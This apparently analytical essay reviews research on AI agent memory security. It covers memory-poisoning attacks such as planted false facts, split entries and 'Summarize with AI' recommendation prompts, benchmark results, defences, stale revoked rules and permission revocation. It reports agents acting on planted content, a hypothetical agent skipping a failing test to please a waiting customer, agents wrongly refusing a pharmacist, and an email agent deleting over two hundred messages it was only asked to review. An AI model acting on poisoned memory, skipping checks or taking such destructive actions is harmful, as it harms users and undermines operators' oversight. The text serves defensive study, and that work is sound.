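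The comparison with a hospital is weaker when someone wants to know why a choice was made. A hospital can question the doctor, who may remember something that isn't in the notes. If the release manager asks the agent in a new session on Thursday why it deployed on Wednesday, the agent can only write another rationale from its stored records, which may well repeat the first one without independently confirming it.

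Unflattering reasons also deserve more weight than flattering ones. If an agent writes "the customer is waiting, so I'll skip the failing test", the operator has good reason to step in, even if other factors contributed to the choice. Careful and careless agents would both write "All tests passed" when the tests pass, so that entry doesn't distinguish them. Before relying on such entries to let the release agent deploy unsupervised, the manager should give it a failing test in a test environment, mention a waiting customer, and see whether it stops.

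## Memory poisoning

In memory poisoning, an attacker deliberately plants the kind of false line that got into the release agent's memory by mistake. In an ordinary prompt injection, text in an email, a web page or other material makes an agent follow the text's author instead of its user. An injection that works within one session stops working when the session ends, so the attacker has to get the text in front of the agent every time. Memory poisoning, by contrast, needs only one successful write, as Dash, Ge and colleagues point out in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026).

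An ordinary injection usually doesn't change what an agent does later, even if the agent stores it. Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026), in *When Agents Remember Too Much*, gave ordinary injection text to five agents with memory. The agents stored it about as often as text written specifically to poison their memories, but it changed their later behavior in at most 16.7% of tests, partly because their searches rarely returned it.

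A planted error in a memory file can have exactly the same wording as an honest mistake. An attacker can also design the error to pass a check by choosing the topic, imitating the style of real notes and trying again after a failure. A check that catches most honest mistakes may therefore miss many planted errors.

### From a comment to an action

Suppose that in session 52 the release agent reviews a change to the billing program. Someone outside the company has left a comment on the change that misstates the approval policy. Several things have to happen before this comment can affect a later deploy.

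First, the agent has to store the attacker's text. Dash and colleagues describe four ways this can happen. The text may ask the agent to remember something. The agent's standing instructions may tell it to save useful information. Compaction may carry the text into a summary. Or the agent may turn a finished task into a reusable procedure that includes a step the attacker introduced. Only the first way requires the text to contain a command to save it, because in the others the model decides what to keep.

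Storing the false claim can make it look more reliable. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes tests in which agents' notes sometimes expressed a user's claim more confidently than the user had. An agent could similarly shorten "a contributor says one approval is enough" to "one approval is enough", which removes the only sign that the claim came from an outsider.

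When a search returns the note for a later request, the comment is no longer in the context window, so a tool that examines only the current session finds nothing suspicious in the request.

Finally, the false rule can spread into new notes through the feedback loop that Du describes, and those notes have no link to the comment. Lin and colleagues cite a study of agents that learned procedures from their own past work. Removing the harmful procedures recovered little of the agents' lost performance. When everything derived from those procedures was also removed, the agents recovered more of it, but not all.

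### One planted text in five memory systems

MemoryDojo, the benchmark by Yang and colleagues, measures how far planted text gets through these stages. It contains 155 trajectories, each a series of 3 to 60 sessions in which an agent does office work, plans travel, handles bank payments or sends messages on Slack. The planted text appears once, at the end of a tool result, usually in the first session. After that, the agent gets only ordinary tasks. The attacker's aims include a small payment to a particular account and a recommendation for a particular hotel.

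Yang and colleagues measured how often the agent's search returned planted content in later tasks, whether word for word, reworded or in part. They also measured how often the agent did what the attacker wanted in those tasks. Multiplying the two gives the share of all later tasks that the attack affected. For Letta, with a version of the text that nobody had tuned to work better, the result was

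0.6488 × 0.2359 = 0.1530, or 15.3%.

The table shows the same measures for all five systems, using GPT-5.6 Luna and the 93 trajectories that each contained only one kind of work.

| System | Stored | Retrieved in later tasks | Acted on when retrieved | Later tasks affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 98.9% | 89.8% | 23.4% | 21.0% |
| Memora | 97.9% | 86.2% | 23.7% | 20.4% |
| Letta | 98.9% | 64.9% | 23.6% | 15.3% |
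| Mem0 | 60.8% | 56.7% | 13.9% | 7.9% |
| Graphiti | 98.4% | 33.4% | 23.2% | 7.8% |

Four of the systems almost always stored the planted content, and their agents acted on it about equally often once it reached them. The differences among these four come mainly from retrieval. A-MEM searches notes that can contain much of the original session. Memora stores facts with links to the conversations behind them, and can return those conversations as well. Mem0 stored the content less often, probably because its fact extraction dropped some of it.

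Graphiti, the engine behind Zep, keeps the original text but returns only the facts it has extracted. In one banking run, its store contained the planted text word for word, but the facts returned to the agent did not include it. A design like this could let people keep complete sources for checking without passing all of them to the agent.

Memora shows the opposite risk. In one case, its search returned a harmless fact along with the linked conversation, which contained the planted text. A person who reviewed only the matching facts would have missed that text.

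The damage was also distributed differently across runs, which the averages don't show. Attacks succeeded at least once in 45.7% of A-MEM's runs but only 16.7% of Letta's. The published figures imply that affected runs averaged about seven affected tasks with Letta and three or four with A-MEM. This may be because Letta includes its core memory in every session, so the agent keeps seeing any planted content that gets into it.

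These results are for fairly unsophisticated attacks. When Yang and colleagues used wording refined through automated testing, the share of affected tasks rose in all five systems, reaching 46.3% in Letta. Retrieval in Letta rose by only about 7 percentage points, but the share of retrieved content that the agent acted on rose from 23.6% to 64.1%.

A long history of ordinary use changed the ranking. In another experiment, 31 trajectories mixed all four kinds of work. The agent did the same series of tasks either with an empty memory or with about 50 harmless conversations already stored.

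| System | Tasks affected, starting with an empty memory | Tasks affected, starting with a long history |
|---|---|---|
| Letta | 14.3% | 0.0% |
| Memora | 8.4% | 5.3% |
| A-MEM | 8.2% | 4.7% |
| Mem0 | 6.4% | 2.6% |
| Graphiti | 2.7% | 1.5% |

With the history in place, Letta went from the most affected system to the least. Its search returned planted content in 7.9% of later tasks instead of 55.7%, and the agent never acted on it. Yang and colleagues suggest that the existing memories influenced which new information Letta moved into its core memory. An operator can't rely on a test with an empty memory to predict how an agent will behave after months of use.

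A full memory doesn't make an agent safe either. Memora's agent still did what the attacker wanted at least once in 45% of runs. The harmless conversations were general chats, such as a request for documentaries to watch. A memory full of notes about deploys might compete more strongly with a false note about deploys, or make that note look more plausible.

### False memories about the user

*Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) studies "sleeper memory poisoning", in which a document leads an assistant to store a false statement about its user, such as a preference the user never expressed. The statement has no effect until a later conversation makes it relevant.

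They tested six models, all now behind the current best, and measured each stage separately. When the models managed their own memory, GPT-5.5 stored 99.8% of false memories about preferences, beliefs and similar matters, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored 64.2%. For false memories meant to change how an agent uses its tools, GPT-5.5 stored 91.5% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored 6.5%. GPT-5.5 also stored fewer false memories when the surrounding software was modelled on Claude's or Gemini's than when it was modelled on ChatGPT's.

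The topic of the later request made an even larger difference. Retrieval returned the false memory 90% to 98% of the time for related requests, compared with 3% to 18% for unrelated ones, so an operator who checks an agent with a few unrelated questions would probably miss the false memory.

In the paper's most prominent result, false memories caused the actions the attacker intended in 60% to 89% of tests, counting only related tasks in which the agent already had the false memory in its context. When failures to store or retrieve the memory are included, the attack succeeded in 3% to 66% of related agent tasks, depending on the model. For conversations on related topics, the range was 41% to 74%.

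Pulipaka and colleagues also tried 25 attacks on each of three public chat services. ChatGPT and Claude each stored the false memory in 24 cases, and Kimi did so in 22. The researchers chose attacks that had already worked in their experiments, so these results confirm that real products were vulnerable but don't show how often an arbitrary attack would succeed.

### Commands, false facts and false precedents

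Dash and colleagues trace memory poisoning to nine weaknesses. Two are in the models, which can't reliably separate instructions from data or keep track of where text came from. Two are in the prompts, such as a vague rule to save anything important. The other five are in the software, which, for example, saves whatever the model decides to save without checking it first.

Dash and colleagues derived six kinds of attack from these weaknesses and tested them on OpenClaw, a personal agent, and on Hermes. Both agents used GPT-OSS-120B and their default settings. The researchers report how often each agent stored the planted content, and how often the stored content then influenced a later session. The table shows the product of these two rates. For false facts in Hermes, for example, the rates were 64.5% and 42.1%, so the attack succeeded from start to finish in 27% of tests.

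| What the attacker plants | Why the agent stores it | OpenClaw | Hermes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A request to remember something | It treats the text as an instruction | 8% | 37% |
| A request that depends on a common reply from the user | The reply seems to authorise it | 9% | 70% |
| A claim repeated across the material | Compaction treats repetition as a sign of importance | 5% | 59% |
| A false fact | It looks useful | 0.5% | 27% |
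| A false record of a past success | It looks like experience | 4% | 26% |
| A task with a harmful step | The agent saves the task as a procedure | Not applicable | 36% |

Hermes was more vulnerable than OpenClaw because it saves more freely and loads its memory at the start of every session, whereas OpenClaw's agent has to search for a memory. Dash and colleagues conclude that the designs that help agents with long tasks also make them easier to poison. But they tested only one model, which was instructed to treat some of the material as untrusted, so other combinations of model and instructions may give different results.

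False facts and precedents had lower success rates than most of the other attacks, but they are harder to detect. Dash and colleagues tried four tools designed to catch prompt injections. The best one caught 84% of the attacks that contained commands or other obvious patterns, but only 43% of the false facts, precedents and procedures. Retraining or adapting three of the tools for memory poisoning didn't solve the problem. Torres and colleagues found an even larger gap when they asked GPT-5.4 mini to look for injections. It flagged 85% of messages with forceful instructions, but only 6% of messages that made polite requests or stated false facts. These tools look for commands, so they can miss a plausible lie about company policy that doesn't contain any.

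### Attempts outside the laboratory

Companies have already tried to plant memories for advertising. Microsoft (2026) looked at links in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 different prompts in them, from 31 companies, written to make AI assistants remember something in the company's favour. Most were instructions to treat a website as a trusted or authoritative source. The companies worked in finance, health, law and other fields, and one sold security products. Microsoft calls the practice AI recommendation poisoning.

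The prompts were typically behind buttons labelled "Summarize with AI". Clicking one opens the user's assistant with a prefilled request to summarise the page and also to remember the company. Website owners can add these buttons with free, ready-made software, which helps explain how the practice spread.

Microsoft counted attempts, whether or not they succeeded. It notes that the results varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour reported earlier. The count covers only links that appeared in email, so it doesn't show how common the practice is on the web as a whole.

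A successful attempt could still affect which sources an assistant trusts. In Hagar's experiments, one remembered sentence about a publisher the user liked made agents far more likely to put that publisher among their first sources. A company that got itself remembered as a trusted source might gain a similar advantage in every related conversation. Microsoft adds that an assistant might also trust comments that strangers post on the company's site.

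Microsoft advises people to look through their assistant's saved memories and delete any they don't remember creating. It also says that users may not realise anything is wrong, and wouldn't know how to check if they did. The advice is sound, but it only helps people who know that the settings page exists and have a reason to open it.

### Whether a reader can find the planted entry

Readable memory helps people repair the damage once they know what to remove. *MemPoison* (Gao, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks on ten models using 1,227 cases. Removing the planted entries from what the agent received fixed 89% to 96% of the corrupted answers, depending on the kind of attack. But the researchers already knew which entries to remove, while a release manager with a folder of notes has to find them first.

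Planted content is harder to remove once it has been copied or reworded. In MemoryDojo's basic test of A-MEM, in about 40% of the tasks where the agent retrieved planted content, at least some of it came from entries written or changed after the original attack. In 8%, all of it came from such entries, so deleting the original would not have kept the false content from the agent. A search for the attacker's exact words could also miss an entry that the agent had paraphrased.

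An attacker can also spread a false message over several entries, each of which looks harmless on its own. For example, the attacker might add one note that a second server for software packages exists, another that it is faster, and a third with its address. Together, these notes could lead the release agent to download from a server that the attacker controls.

Other entries look harmless because they apply only in a particular situation. A note that adds an outside address to the recipients of one annual report might stay in memory for eleven months without changing anything. Testing the agent during that time would expose the note only if someone asked for the report.

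Gao and colleagues tested a filter that checks such entries for consistency before storing them. The table shows the share of tests in which the agent gave the answer the attacker wanted.

| Planted content | No defence | Filter before storing |
|---|---|---|
| One false entry | 45.4% | 4.8% |
| A message split over several entries | 51.7% | 22.5% |
| An entry that matters only in a particular situation | 76.7% | 27.8% |

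The filter removed about 90% of the successful attacks that used a single false entry, but just over half of the split ones. However, a split attack needs the agent's search to return all the pieces together. With filters of this kind in place, the pieces entered memory but the search failed to return them all in 39% of split cases. When it did return them all, the attack usually worked.

A person who approves entries one by one has much the same problem as the filter. Someone who reads the whole file might do better, because they can see the pieces side by side and may know that the company has no second server. These experiments tested software and models, so they didn't measure how often people would notice. In the small studies by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, readers caught only about half of the wrong answers, even though nobody had tried to make those answers deceptive.

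### What each defence checks

The main defences check different things, and each has a cost:

| Defence | What it checks | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Provenance labels | Where an entry came from | May exclude true information from untrusted sources |
| Approval before storing | Whether the entry belongs in memory | A person's time or extra model calls for each entry |
| Separation of data from instructions | Whether outside text may direct the agent | Limits what the agent can do with outside text |
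| Quarantine | Whether anyone has cleared the entry | Useful entries have to wait |
| Rollback | Nothing in advance; it restores an earlier memory | Loses good entries added since |

**Provenance labels** work only if they are correct and stay attached to the text they describe. Lin and colleagues warn that summarizing a claim can hide its untrusted origin, and so can repeating it through a trusted tool or making several sources agree on it. The "Summarize with AI" links put their text in the box where the user normally types, so a system could easily label it as the user's own instruction.

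Even correct labels can have mixed results. Gao and colleagues tested a search that favoured reliable sources. It cut the success rate of split attacks from 51.7% to 17.0%, better than the filter in the earlier table, but the success rate of single false entries fell only from 45.4% to 43.7%. According to work cited by Lin and colleagues, a stronger preference for trusted sources can improve accuracy under attack. However, it can also exclude legitimate evidence.

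A person or a model can **approve memories before they are stored**. Hermes lets a person do this, and Lin and colleagues describe a system in which people check proposed memories and then freeze the approved set. Torres and colleagues tested an automatic version, AM-Sentry. In its strictest setting, one model scores each proposed memory on seven points, including its source, whether it contradicts other memories and whether it could change the agent's behaviour. Ordinary software applies thresholds to the scores, and a second model then looks for signs that the text has manipulated the first model.

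Without a defence, the agents in this study stored about 98% of the planted messages. AM-Sentry's strictest setting reduced this to 15% on average with three of the four models, but the fourth, a small Llama model, still stored 77%. A second check, run when the agent retrieves a memory, brought the rate of successful attacks below 12% for the three stronger models and to about 20% for Llama. Where the agents' answers got worse, their F1 scores typically fell by only 0.01 to 0.04. Gao and colleagues found that a combination of three defences reduced corrupted answers from 62.6% to 10.7%, while accuracy on tasks without an attack fell only slightly, from 94.4% to 93.8%.

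These results probably overstate the protection against a determined attacker, because Torres and colleagues tested only attackers who didn't know about AM-Sentry. Pulipaka and colleagues tested a carefully tuned instruction not to form memories from outside content. It reduced the share of false memories that Kimi-K2.6 stored from 95.0% to 6.2%, but the share rose to 64.6% after they adapted the attack to the instruction.

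**Separating data from instructions** can also begin with the prompt. Pulipaka and colleagues put markers around outside content and told the models not to form memories from it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro then stored none of the false memories about preferences and beliefs. GPT-5.4 still stored 69.6%, and 84.0% under an adaptive attack, so markers that work well with one model may do little with another.

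Software can enforce the separation more firmly. Lin and colleagues describe systems that restrict how untrusted content can influence an agent's tool calls. Under such a restriction, a stranger's comment could supply text for the release notes but couldn't change how many approvals a deploy needs. But people often want a memory to guide the agent's actions. A saved procedure is little use if the agent is never allowed to follow it, so someone still has to decide which sources can supply procedures.

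**Quarantine** is a less drastic way to use provenance. The system keeps an entry from an unknown source but withholds it from the agent until a person or another check clears it. Dash and colleagues recommend this but didn't test it. For the release agent, the company could quarantine only entries about approvals, payments or recipients, so people would have far fewer to review.

### Rollback and repair

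If planted content gets into an agent's memory, the company has to remove it. Rollback restores an earlier saved version of the memory, so nobody has to find every copy and paraphrase of the planted content. It works only if that version was saved before the content was planted, which may have been months ago.

Lin and colleagues, most of whom work at MemTensor, a company that develops memory systems, include rollback among five requirements for governing memory. The other four are authorised writes, traceable origins, searches limited to what the requester may see, and tests that deleted content is really inaccessible. They define a correct rollback at time t to an earlier time t₀ as

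L(rollback(M_t, t₀)) = P_t(L(M_t₀))

where L(M) is the part of the memory that the agent can use, and P_t applies the deletions and access rules in force at time t. In other words, the company gets its old memory back without anything it has since deleted or any access it has since withdrawn.

This definition doesn't mention ordinary corrections. Suppose the release manager finds the false comment from session 52 and restores a copy from before session 15. That copy contains "one reviewer suffices to approve a deploy", which the manager later corrected. Unless the system treats the edit as a deletion of the old wording, the rollback brings the mistake back. The manager would have to find and reapply the corrections made since that copy was saved.

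Selective repair removes the planted entry and whatever depends on it, which avoids losing months of good notes. How many memories it erases depends on how the system records dependencies. Lin and colleagues report a test of a system that treats everything a model could see while writing a memory as a source of that memory. Deleting 1% of the original messages erased 73% of the memories when the model summarised whole sessions, but 3.8% when it summarised four messages at a time. Summaries of small passages are therefore much easier to repair, though the agent ends up with more of them.

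Neither method reverses what the agent has already done. A company that removes a false payment instruction from memory still has to recover the payments the agent made because of it. The company needs an execution log to do this, one that shows which sessions received the planted entry and what the agent did in them.

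## Memory after a rule or a permission is revoked

An agent's memory can cause harm even when nobody has planted anything in it and every entry was correct when the agent stored it. Companies replace rules, move people off projects and withdraw permissions, and each of these changes can leave outdated entries in the agent's memory.

| What changes | What can remain | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A new rule replaces an old one | The text of the old rule | Deploys now need two approvals, but the agent still finds a line that asks for one |
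| A person or agent loses access to a source | Notes that an agent derived from it | A contractor can't open a contract any more, but can read a plan based on it |
| Someone withdraws a delegated permission | Permissions that depended on it | A manager leaves, but an agent keeps the access that the manager gave it |

### Old rules that a search still returns

Many memory systems use soft revocation, which means they mark an outdated record as invalid but keep it. Zep's dated facts work this way. People need the old records to explain past actions, but the mark protects an agent only if something checks it each time the agent searches its memory. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) uses the term "retrieval-time validity" for whether a record is still current when the agent reads it, and looks for this property in the memory systems Graphiti, Zep, Mem0, LangMem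 and Cognee.

The experiment used nine scenarios, most of which paired a revoked rule that permitted a harmful action with a current rule that forbade it. In one, the revoked rule allowed a deploy with only one reviewer's approval. An agent received an ordinary question and the records in its memory that most closely matched it, then chose between a safe and an unsafe action. It saw the text of the records but not their dates or marks, which applications usually leave out of the prompt. Nine models each went through every scenario ten times.

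In the main test, the researchers stored the old rule already marked as revoked. Cognee and LangMem kept no record of the old rule, and Mem0's default search filtered it out. Graphiti returned it, and so did Mem0 after the researchers switched off the filter. In both cases, the revoked rule ranked first in every scenario, above its replacement. The table shows how often the agents then chose the unsafe action.

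| Protection | Unsafe actions in 1,620 trials |
|---|---|
| None | 43.1% |
| An instruction to disregard superseded facts | 37.2% |
| A check of the chosen action against current policy | 18.1% |
| A filter that removes revoked records from the search results | 0% |

The instruction achieved little because nothing in the agent's context showed which of the two rules was superseded. The check of the chosen action did better, but the researchers gave it the text of the revoked rules, which it wouldn't have in ordinary use.

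The 43.1% combines two set-ups that an operator should judge differently. Graphiti produced unsafe actions in 44.2% of trials with its default settings. Mem0 produced them in 42.1% of trials with the filter off, but in none of its 810 trials with the filter on. The claim in the paper's abstract that no system enforces revocation by default is too strong for this test.

The statement is better supported when the system has to notice the change by itself, as it would if the release manager typed that deploys need two approvals again. A second test used plain text in which a new rule replaced an old one. Mem0, LangMem and Cognee marked the old rule as revoked in none of the nine scenarios, Graphiti in four and Zep in six. Zep's marks didn't help, because the edition tested never passed them on to the application. Zep's documentation describes prepared text that includes each fact's end date,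 so another edition or set-up may do better.

The rate of unsafe actions also varied by scenario. It was 77.8% in the deploy scenario and 94.4% in a scenario about sending personal data to outside vendors. In the five scenarios where the system prompt explicitly forbade the unsafe action, the rate was 12.9%, and most of those cases came from a single scenario about deleting backups. The prohibition may not explain the whole gap, because the scenarios with and without it covered different topics. The release agent is closer to the scenarios without an explicit prohibition, since its instruction file requires "the required approvals" without giving a number.

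Rates for individual models ranged from 15.0% to 60.0% and had no clear relation to general ability. All nine models are well behind the current best. The revoked rules may have ranked first in every search partly because of how the researchers wrote them. The researchers point out that these rules tended to use more absolute wording, which similarity search favours.

### A guard for systems without reliable marks

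Because an application can't filter by revocation marks it never receives, Shen and colleagues built a guard between the agent and its memory. The guard first removes any record marked as revoked. If two of the remaining records conflict about the same subject, it withholds the older one. If it can't determine which is older, it keeps both and reports the conflict. An early version guessed which was older from the order of the search results. With one memory system, this led it to withhold the current rule, which raised the rate of unsafe actions from 0% to 100%.

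The final version still makes mistakes. When the old rules carried marks, it withheld all 30 revoked records and no current ones, but it used the same marks as the simple filter. In the plain-text test, where it often had to rely on conflicts, it wrongly withheld 22 of 132 current records. On Zep, it withheld only 4 of 14 revoked records.

The effect on behaviour was also mixed. Unsafe actions fell from 364 to 315 in 810 trials on Zep, and to zero on Mem0, where the simple filter had left 5 with one setting and 24 with the other. They rose from 44 to 53 on Cognee and from 81 to 83 on Graphiti. The researchers tested their own design on their own scenarios, so its error rates could be higher elsewhere. An operator with reliable marks should use the filter, and could use the guard's second step to find conflicts for a person to settle.

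### When the agent writes the old rule down again

The filter's perfect score comes from trials in which the agent read its memory once and stored nothing. Ordinary agents record what they did. After session 15, the release agent might store "deployed billing with one approval". That record is true and current and has no revocation mark, but an agent that reads it later could infer that one approval is enough.

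Shen and colleagues tested this with Graphiti. Whenever an agent had followed a revoked rule, they stored its decision as an ordinary record and gave a related task to a new agent. Even with the filter on, the new agent chose the unsafe action in 71.6% of 356 runs, and the rate was 83.1% two tasks later. When Graphiti's own process decided what to keep, it stored only 12% of the decisions, and the rate was 7.5% on the next task and 12.8% two tasks later. A company that deliberately records its agents' decisions is therefore more exposed to this problem than one that lets Graphiti choose what to store.

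A second agent offers little protection if it reads the same memory. When one agent had followed the revoked rule, a reviewing agent given a separately worded question made the same choice in 96.3% of cases. Even when the first agent stored nothing, the reviewer did so in 81.7% of cases, because its own search also returned the old rule. Filtering every agent's searches brought the rate to zero if the filter was in place before any agent acted on the rule. An operator who turns the filter on later also has to find the notes that agents have written by then.

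### Notes derived from a confidential source

The same kind of search is necessary when someone loses access to a document. Suppose the release agent receives a confidential contract showing that the largest customer in the West region will leave in June. In session 60, it summarises the contract for the release manager. In session 61, it reads that summary together with the company's release calendar and writes a plan:

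> Leave West until July. The busiest account there will be gone.

A contractor who helps with releases had permission to read the contract but never opened it. The company now moves the contractor to another project and removes the permission. The contractor can no longer open the contract, but the plan is still in a shared folder. The plan doesn't mention the contract or the customer's name, so a search for either would miss it.

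To find the plan, the system needs a record of what went into each note. Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane (2026), in *Forget the Lineage*, call the sources of a note its parents. The lineage closure of a source s is s itself plus everything derived from it, directly or through other notes:

Cl(s) = {s} ∪ {o : s is an ancestor of o}

Here, Cl(contract) contains the contract, the summary and the plan. The system can compute this set easily if it saved each note's parents when it wrote the note.

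Which items should count as parents is less obvious. A model doesn't reliably report what influenced a sentence, so the cautious rule is to count everything in its context when it wrote the note. A narrower rule counts only the few items that most resemble the note. Ameur and colleagues compared the two rules using 71 secrets, such as door codes, planted in long conversations that a 7-billion-parameter model summarised. The model copied 60 of the secrets exactly into at least one note each. After the researchers removed the secrets and everything traced to them under each rule, the notes left under the narrow rule still revealed the topic of 13 secrets, while those left under the cautious rule revealed none.

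The cautious rule also catches many harmless notes. In Ameur and colleagues' tests, deleting 1% of messages erased 73% of the notes when the model summarised whole sessions, but only 3.8% when it worked from four messages at a time. If someone removes a random share p of the original messages, a note that draws on f of them survives with a probability of about

(1 − p)^f

When p is 1%, a note based on 4 messages survives 96% of the time, and one based on 100 messages survives 37%.

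Those figures are for deletion. When a single person loses access, it is enough to block that person from the notes rather than delete them. But this also restricts more notes than necessary. If the release agent had the contract in its context while writing a note about the test server, that note would become confidential too. Agents would avoid much of this by reading sensitive documents in separate, short sessions.

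### Passing access limits on to derived notes

One method is to give each stored item a list of the people who may see it. In the design that Liu (2026), in *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory*, describes, a note that combines several sources can be shown only to people who may see all of them:

Aud(note) = Aud(source 1) ∩ Aud(source 2) ∩ …

Everyone in the company may see the release calendar, but only the manager, a lawyer and the contractor could see the contract. The plan drew on both, so at first only those three would have been able to read it. A system can also write separate notes for each audience, so that the engineers get a plan based only on the calendar.

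Changes made after a note exists are harder to handle. If the system computed the plan's list in session 61 and never updates it, the contractor stays on the list. *MAP-Graph* (2026), a design for shared memory, checks a note's stored limits and its direct sources each time an agent searches. This would protect the summary, whose direct source is the contract. A check that goes back only one step could still miss the plan, whose direct source is the summary.

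*ClawMMU* (2026) uses counters to handle longer chains. Each stored page has a counter that goes up when its owner revokes the page, and each derived note records the counter values of all the pages it came from. If the contract's counter was 3 when the agent wrote the plan and is now 4, the plan is no longer valid. The mismatch appears when an agent tries to use the plan, so nobody has to find it in advance. This method suits a source that nobody should use any more, because it would block the manager as well as the contractor from using the plan.

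A search also has to apply access limits before it ranks records by relevance. *MAP-Graph* warns that if the search only lowers a forbidden record's score, that record can still rank first when it closely matches the request.

Liu tested this kind of exclusion on 10,000 generated histories of private and group conversations. An ordinary search included at least one forbidden item in 82% of the contexts it prepared. Two memory designs that checked the audience first included none in 200,000 contexts. That follows from their design, so their effect on useful results is more informative. They found 97% of the relevant evidence that the people present were entitled to see, compared with 67% for the ordinary search, where facts about other people took up some of the slots in the results.

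The protection depends on the system correctly identifying who is in the conversation. If it mistakes the contractor for an employee with the same name, it will apply the wrong list. Liu also explains how to remove a person from stored audiences but did not test this.

### How well agents govern a shared memory

Many agents get the access rules in their prompt and have to apply them. *GATEMEM* (June 2026) is a benchmark that measures how well this works when many people share one assistant. It has 91 long simulated histories set in hospitals, offices, schools and households, with an average of 13 people in each. During each history, facts and permissions change, and people ask the assistant to forget things. Across all the histories, people ask the assistant 2,218 test questions. Some of these are legitimate, but in others the person asks for information they aren't allowed to see or tries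 to recover information the assistant should have forgotten.

These are the results for GPT-5.4 in the office histories:

| Set-up | Legitimate questions answered correctly | Access-control failures | Forgetting failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole history in the prompt | 89.6% | 33.9% | 4.5% |
| Plain search | 74.0% | 29.8% | 9.5% |
| Search that uses access rules | 76.0% | 19.9% | 6.3% |
| A-MEM | 79.2% | 31.0% | 11.7% |
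| Mem0 | 40.3% | 16.4% | 14.4% |

The agent with the whole history gave the most useful answers but failed on a third of the access questions. Adding access rules to the search reduced failures without making the answers worse, except in the medical histories, where the rules cut access failures from 25.0% to 10.9% but also cut correct answers from 64.8% to 37.1%. Some of the agents using the rules on those histories refused people entitled to an answer, such as a pharmacist who asked for a patient's current medication.

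The choice of model mattered at least as much. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, with the whole office history in its prompt, failed on 69.0% of access questions and 64.9% of forgetting questions. All the models tested are now old, and current ones may do considerably better.

*GATEMEM* also counts a response of the wrong type as a failure, even if it reveals nothing. For example, an agent could fail by refusing to discuss a deleted fact when it should have replied that it had no such memory. In a subtler failure, a relative asked whether a patient was the one with the dermatology chart or the one with the chart about a sexually transmitted infection, and the agent with A-MEM labelled its answer as redacted but then named one of the two.

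The benchmark measures forgetting only by what the assistant reveals, so a system could pass while the deleted fact remained in its database, search index or an old summary. The release manager would have the same problem with the plan about West, since a few careful answers to the contractor's questions wouldn't show that the plan was gone.

### Permissions that depend on other permissions

People and agents can also pass permissions on, and when one permission ends, the other may or may not end too. *ResidualAuth* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) explains this with two worlds. In both, an organisation has allowed Agent 1 to export data, Agent 1 has passed this permission to Agent 2, and Agent 2 has scheduled an export. The only difference is that in World B, the organisation has also given Agent 2 the permission directly.

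| | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| Grants | Organisation → Agent 1 → Agent 2 | The same, plus organisation → Agent 2 |
| Who may export now | Both agents | Both agents |
| Who may export after the organisation revokes Agent 1's permission | Neither agent | Agent 2 |

Before the revocation, a memory entry such as "Agents 1 and 2 may export data" is correct in both worlds. Afterwards, the scheduled export must be stopped in World A but may go ahead in World B, and the agent cannot tell from the entry which world it is in.

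Choi and colleagues prove how much a description of current access can leave out. Take an organisation and four other parties, with a chain of grants:

organisation → 1 → 2 → 3 → 4

All four have the permission. Six further grants could skip ahead in the chain:

- organisation → 2, organisation → 3 and organisation → 4
- 1 → 3 and 1 → 4
- 2 → 4

Each of these six grants can be present or absent without changing who has the permission or who can reach whom through the grants. So 2⁶ = 64 different sets of grants give the same current access, and telling them apart takes 6 bits, one for each grant. With N parties besides the organisation, it takes at least N(N − 1)/2 bits.

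Each of the six can determine the outcome of a later case. For example, if parties 1 and 2 both revoke whatever they granted to party 3, party 3 keeps its permission only if the organisation had also granted it directly.

A summary of who has access today will normally omit grants that seem redundant, but the effect of a later revocation can depend on those grants. Recording them all would take little storage, since six bits are enough here and even ten parties need only 45.

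Cancelling everything that came through the revoked permission is unsafe. In World B, it could also remove the access that Agent 2 holds independently. *VERA* (2026) gives a more ordinary example, a task agent that has authority from both a scheduling agent and a billing agent. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026) adds that cancelling everything can still miss a message, reservation or prepared transaction that an agent has already handed to another system. In World A, something has to check the permission again when the export runs, even if it was checked when the export was scheduled.

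### What models do with incomplete records of permissions

Choi and colleagues tested models on pairs of cases built like the two worlds. The cases in each pair had the same current access and the same later revocation but opposite correct answers, and a model passed a pair only if it got both right. Four open-weight models passed 0, 0, 0 and 2 of 16 pairs when they received an extract of the events limited to 256 tokens. They passed 16, 16, 16 and 15 when they also received a trusted system's decision on the request.

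The improvement shows that the models used a correct decision when they had one, but not that they could have worked it out themselves, because the decision was the answer. A test with GPT-5.6 gives more evidence about the cause. The model passed 30 of 32 pairs when it could read the complete history and none when it had the extract. Both cases in each pair had produced the same extract, so nobody could have used it to distinguish them.

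Models sometimes lost information even when they had enough space to keep it. In another test, two models updated their own record of grants as events arrived, with room for 1,024 tokens. Qwen passed 57 of 96 pairs and Gemma 61. When given an exact list of the grants, which always fitted in the same space, they passed 94 and 88. The prompts also differed, because those used with the models' own records warned that the records might have gaps. However, a replay by ordinary software confirmed that many of the records were faulty. For example, some kept a grant without the one it depended on.

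Similar losses occur with simpler permissions. Cerruti, Okamoto and Erol (2026), in *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering*, had one model maintain a memory of changing permissions and another act on it without seeing the original messages. In one of their cases, a buyer is allowed to order lunches and coffee from a caterer for up to $6,000. An approver later limits the permission to lunches. Then a routine record in the purchasing system lists the caterer under "lunches and reception refreshments". The first model adds refreshments to the permission and the second places an order for them, even though nobody has attacked the system.

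Most errors came from updating the memory step by step. Unauthorised requests led to the action 0.8% of the time when models wrote a structured record from the full history at once, and 27.7% of the time when they revised the record after each batch of messages. Free text did better, at 14.9%, so the structured format didn't prevent these errors. In the worst condition, the memory wrongly showed permission for 45.4% of unauthorised requests.

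The errors rarely came from the acting model. It carried out 99.0% of the requests that the memory wrongly permitted, but only 1 of 390 after the researchers replaced the faulty memory with a correct one. Correcting a permission record can therefore work very well, but the models that corrupted it may do so again at the next update.

Cerruti and colleagues also describe a case from February 2026. When compaction shortened an email agent's context, the agent lost its owner's instruction to confirm before acting. It then deleted more than two hundred messages that the owner had only asked it to review.

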